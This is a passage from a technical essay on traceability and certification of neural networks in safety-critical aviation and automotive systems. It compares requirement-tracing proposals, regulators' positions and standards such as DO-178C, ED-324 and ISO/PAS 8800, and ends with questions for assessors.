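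Two networks that are both wrong may still disagree, in which case the monitor detects the error. This is likely when they confuse one sign with another, because there are many possible wrong signs. But when both networks miss the sign, the monitor has nothing to compare and can't detect the error. Missed signs are the dangerous case for a system that warns of holding positions.

The separate datasets also share a weakness, because both follow the same data requirements, which list dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk but not night. If an airline used the system at night, neither network's training data would have had to include comparable images.

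Dmitriev and colleagues also use the architecture to justify developing each network only to level D, although the whole system is at level C. The argument comes from an earlier paper, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*. EASA may not accept it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, being part of a larger system is not enough for the agency to allow a network a lower level. The Runway Sign Classifier relies on redundancy, which is a better reason, so EASA's position doesn't clearly rule out the lower level. But justifying it would require a count of joint errors for fog, snow and each of the other conditions separately, and the study doesn't include one.

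### Which artefact counts as a requirement

A-4#6 fails only because Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as the low-level requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain this choice in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. In their workflow, training happens before software development. Programmers receive a finished network, which is a series of simple arithmetic operations, and write the code from it. Engineers already work like this when they design a control system as a diagram and derive code from it.

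This solves the tracing problem at level D, where DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements. At level C the problem returns.

How the weights are classified can decide what developers have to prove. DO-178C has another category that seems to suit weights, the parameter data item, which is a file of values that changes what a program does without changing its code. But developers who use such a file must verify all the behaviour that results from its contents, and an objective requiring this applies even at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues openly say that they keep the weights out of this category because they consider such verification impossible for a large network. An assessor should still notice that this choice removes the duty without changing the weights.

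Three proposals for where the low-level requirements are now compete:

| Proposal | High-level requirements | Low-level requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Dmitriev and colleagues | The datasets, with written requirements above them | The trained network |
| Aravantinos and Diehl | A written statement of what the network must do | None. The training data, architecture and learning configuration take their place |
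| Paul and colleagues | A written statement of what the network must compute | A written requirement on the training data |

The third comes from Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the FAA that isn't FAA policy.

This dispute is partly about terminology. Reviewers can read a written data requirement, but a programmer couldn't write the network's code from it. The programmer would need the trained network, which reviewers can't read. Whichever label a company chooses, there is no readable step between the data and the weights, so the assessor should ask what evidence the company offers for that link.

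### Arguing from a list of failures

Paul and colleagues try to do without that step. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a network that computes the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to the centreline. Another computer turns these values into steering commands. Failure could be catastrophic, so the system is at level A.

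The safety argument uses three properties defined by Michael Holloway. *Intent* means the specified behaviour is what people want. *Correctness* means the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means any part of the product that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity is another form of the search for orphans. Paul and colleagues accept that engineers can't always identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements. Instead, they list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome and require a countermeasure for each, either in the network's component or in the equipment that receives its output. They conclude that if every failure on the list has a countermeasure, no part of the network can do unacceptable harm.

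This follows only if the hazard list is complete, and they concede that completeness is hard to prove for a real-world system. The method moves the search from the code to the hazard list, where people can at least read what they are checking.

Their example shows that ordinary tracing still finds mistakes around a network. The system requirement and the high-level requirement both call for the angle to the centreline, but neither mentions the distance from it, which the network also computes. That output is an orphan, and an assessor can find it without examining the weights. Both requirements also lack a limit on how large an error may be.

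Under the low-level requirement, the training data must include all known variations that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions. The available images come from a camera on the right wing, on one simulated runway. The design also has cameras on the nose and the left wing, so the link from this requirement to the dataset fails for those two cameras.

One countermeasure is an alarm when all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. The study considers a single trained network. If all three units run copies of it, they will tend to make the same mistake together and the alarm will stay silent. Night is the obvious candidate, since the network's squared error there is 15.7, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. (The figure adds metres and degrees, so it can't be converted into a distance from the centreline.)

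### "Traceability objectives are irrelevant"

Darren Cofer of the aerospace company Collins goes further. In the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) calls traceability objectives irrelevant to neural networks because their layers, neurons, weights and individual lines of code do not represent design choices that trace back to specific requirements. Cofer is concerned instead with how developers can show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour.

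Whether the links are enough depends on the network. At level D, Cofer would treat the software as a black box and test it against its requirements, perhaps adding a description of the operational design domain, the datasets and the basic architecture. Certification up to level A is possible for small networks with a few numerical inputs, if the developers can rule out unintended behaviour by proof, by ordinary mathematics or with extremely dense data. Networks that process images can't yet meet that standard.

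One example in the talk is a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. A proof tool confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. This discovery didn't require a link to a neuron, but someone had to write down both properties, so there was still a link from requirement to proof.

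Cofer also suggests rounding a network's inputs to values at which developers have data. This would work well for PLAN-1. Suppose the car rounds the gap to whole metres up to 200 m, and both speeds to steps of 0.5 m/s up to 36 m/s. This gives 201 × 73 × 73, or about 1.07 million, possible inputs, and a computer can test them all. If the car always rounds in the cautious direction, it brakes at most about 7 m too early at 30 m/s. After such a test, the planner can have no unintended behaviour left, whatever its weights are. Networks that take camera images can't be tested this way, because there is no such list of possible images.

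Others want to keep traceability, but for data and process. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA wants developers to document the path from raw data to deployed network partly because this helps engineers find the cause of an anomaly. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, reports a similar demand from Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby, who said in a panel discussion that developers must prove that the training data fully represent the operational domain, including weather, lighting and geometry. Durand calls this hard but manageable.

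The two camps are closer than Cofer's wording suggests. Neither wants links to single weights, and Cofer's list for level D includes the datasets. Cofer is right that a trace matrix with neurons in it would be worthless for almost any network in use today, but "irrelevant" is too strong for the objectives themselves. A-2#5 exists because safety engineers have to be told about unexplained behaviour, and they still have to be told when the method for doing so stops working. Links to data can also help engineers find out why a black-box test failed.

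### Collins's cruise-level network

Collins, Cofer's employer, has taken a network through part of this process with the FAA. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, replacing an algorithm that does the same job but needs much more computation. Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel that the function wasn't new and that the company wanted to test the path to certification. Working out that path with the FAA took more than a year.

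Bezzecchi and colleagues, who include Cofer, list what Collins submitted in place of links to the weights:

- the design of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the datasets, how Collins collected and prepared them, and how it trained the network
- test results showing that the network meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations and recorded the agreement in an approved Issue Paper, which the FAA uses to settle questions its rules don't cover. The network had to meet the full requirements even though it was a small part of a larger system.

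This precedent is important but narrow. The function is at level D, so the case doesn't show how the FAA would treat a missing link at level C. The pilots also decide whether to follow the advice. And because the network imitates an existing algorithm, engineers can compute the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output. These conditions make it easy to apply Ford's principle that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour, not by how engineers implemented it.

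A carmaker could use the precedent for a network that replaces the formula in DEC-1, since the formula supplies the right answer. The precedent is much less useful for PER-1. No algorithm gives the true gap in a camera image, so testers depend on measured labels, which exist only for recorded scenes.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

EASA is moving from guidance to rules. Its concept paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not definitive, and as a basis for later regulation. At first the agency will accept only networks trained before use on labelled data, and none at level A or B. Applicants must address the data and the training process, give measurable bounds on how well the network performs on new inputs, and show that converting it for the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade it.

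EASA followed with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). It contains detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would carry these specifications over into the rules for each part of aviation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency as moving towards such domain-specific requirements. EASA's plans for 2024 to 2027 also include a third issue of the concept paper (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

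The FAA works case by case. Its 2024 roadmap keeps existing methods wherever they are adequate, starts with functions of low criticality and limits the first approvals to networks that don't change in service. It also expects applicants to show that an AI system's decisions trace to requirements. In meetings with industry, the FAA has explained that those requirements should cover properties of the finished network, including the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output, the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. For PER-1, an applicant might have to state how much the estimated gap may change when the image gets slightly darker, and then measure the actual change.

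Opinion is divided on whether the links are enough for certification. Ford told the panel that nobody needs to reinvent assurance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA research report from June 2026, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

Both authorities are waiting for the standard ED-324, which the American body SAE will publish as ARP6983. In August 2025, its drafters planned to publish it in June 2026 and were working through about 1,800 comments (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The worked examples are due in June 2027, so early applicants may have to interpret the standard without them.

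The 2025 draft covers only networks trained on labelled data before use, and only up to level C. The level limit would exclude the following-distance network, because a collision at 108 km/h can kill. The draft's process runs from system requirements through data, training and verification to the code in the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on this process and too little on the finished network. The objection has some force, because a company could document every step and still deliver a network that learned unsafe following distances from tailgating drivers.

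### Car rules and what each set requires

Different standards and regulations apply to cars. ISO 26262 keeps the traditional rule that every safety requirement needs links to its source, the design that implements it and its verification. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts this to AI in road vehicles and treats datasets as products with requirements of their own. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and leaves the choice of methods to the manufacturer. The new UN rules on automated driving also rely on a safety case.

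| Document | Status | Links it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper | Guidance | From the operational domain to the data, and from raw data through training to the deployed network |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | From the AI Act's requirements to data governance, technical documentation and logs |
| FAA roadmap and Issue Papers | In use, case by case | From requirements to the measured behaviour of the finished network |
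| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, up to level C | From system requirements to data, trained network and implementation |
| ISO 26262 | Published | From each safety requirement to its source, design and verification |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | From AI safety requirements to datasets, trained network and safety argument |
| UL 4600 | Published | From each safety claim through an argument to evidence |
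| UN rules on automated driving | New in 2026 | From the claims in the safety case to tests, audits and data from service |

No row requires links to individual weights. ISO 26262 comes closest with "the design that realises it", but a manufacturer could satisfy that wording by linking PER-1 to the network as a whole. The link would be formally correct, but the assessor would learn nothing from it. The safety-case documents avoid this problem because they require an argument for each claim as well as a link. However, they let the manufacturer choose the claims.

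### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

The latest driving networks also take instructions from passengers, which creates hazards that older safety cases don't cover. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for one of these vision-language-action (VLA) models, SimLingo, which drives by camera in the CARLA simulator.

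They begin with the hazard analysis that carmakers use under ISO 26262 and combine the system's functions with nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing or increasing speed. For each combination, they ask what happens if the function fails. They also list safe instructions and their expected outcomes, since a car that refuses every instruction would be useless. They then divide the main goal using two reusable templates, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it carries out adequate ones. They keep dividing each branch until every goal is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it.

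In this structure, a trace link runs from a hazard to a goal to a test result without entering the network. That suits an end-to-end network, which has nothing else to link to, and it would work for E2E-1. Suppose a passenger says "go faster" while the car is 105 m behind another at 30 m/s. DEC-1 requires a gap of 103 m, so the car would soon have to refuse. The safety case needs a goal for this, but "vehicle increasing speed" is too broad a situation, because the same instruction is harmless with 300 m of free road. An assessor would want it split by gap and closing rate, like the cells of the coverage matrix.

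Two details of the method need fixing before anyone uses it on a road. Yu and colleagues justify the goal of accepting safe instructions partly by the penalty points the car would otherwise collect in the simulator, but improving a benchmark score is not a safety argument. For the lowest-level goals, the written procedure is to search the system's documents for suitable evidence and attach it, with no step for when none exists. Yu and colleagues do say that the goals can reveal missing safety requirements, but a tool that followed the written steps could attach the closest match instead of revealing the gap.

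### Questions for any link

An assessor can ask the following questions about any link, whether it ends at an image, a proof or a line of code.

- What exactly does the link claim? "SYS-1 links to 5,000 recordings" may mean that the recordings show short gaps, or that they show drivers responding properly to them.
- Who compared the two ends, and how many links did they reject? A review that has never rejected one may not have been a review.
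- Does the evidence cover the whole requirement or only part of it?
- Which weights file does the evidence belong to, and is that file in the car?
- Which inputs, outputs and known behaviours have no link?
- Would the evidence look different if the requirement were broken? Full statement coverage would not.
- Does the link depend on a safeguard elsewhere, and would removing that safeguard reopen it?
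- If the argument needs two components to fail independently, in how many tests did both fail, and under which conditions?
- Who repeats the check after retraining, and what result would stop the release?
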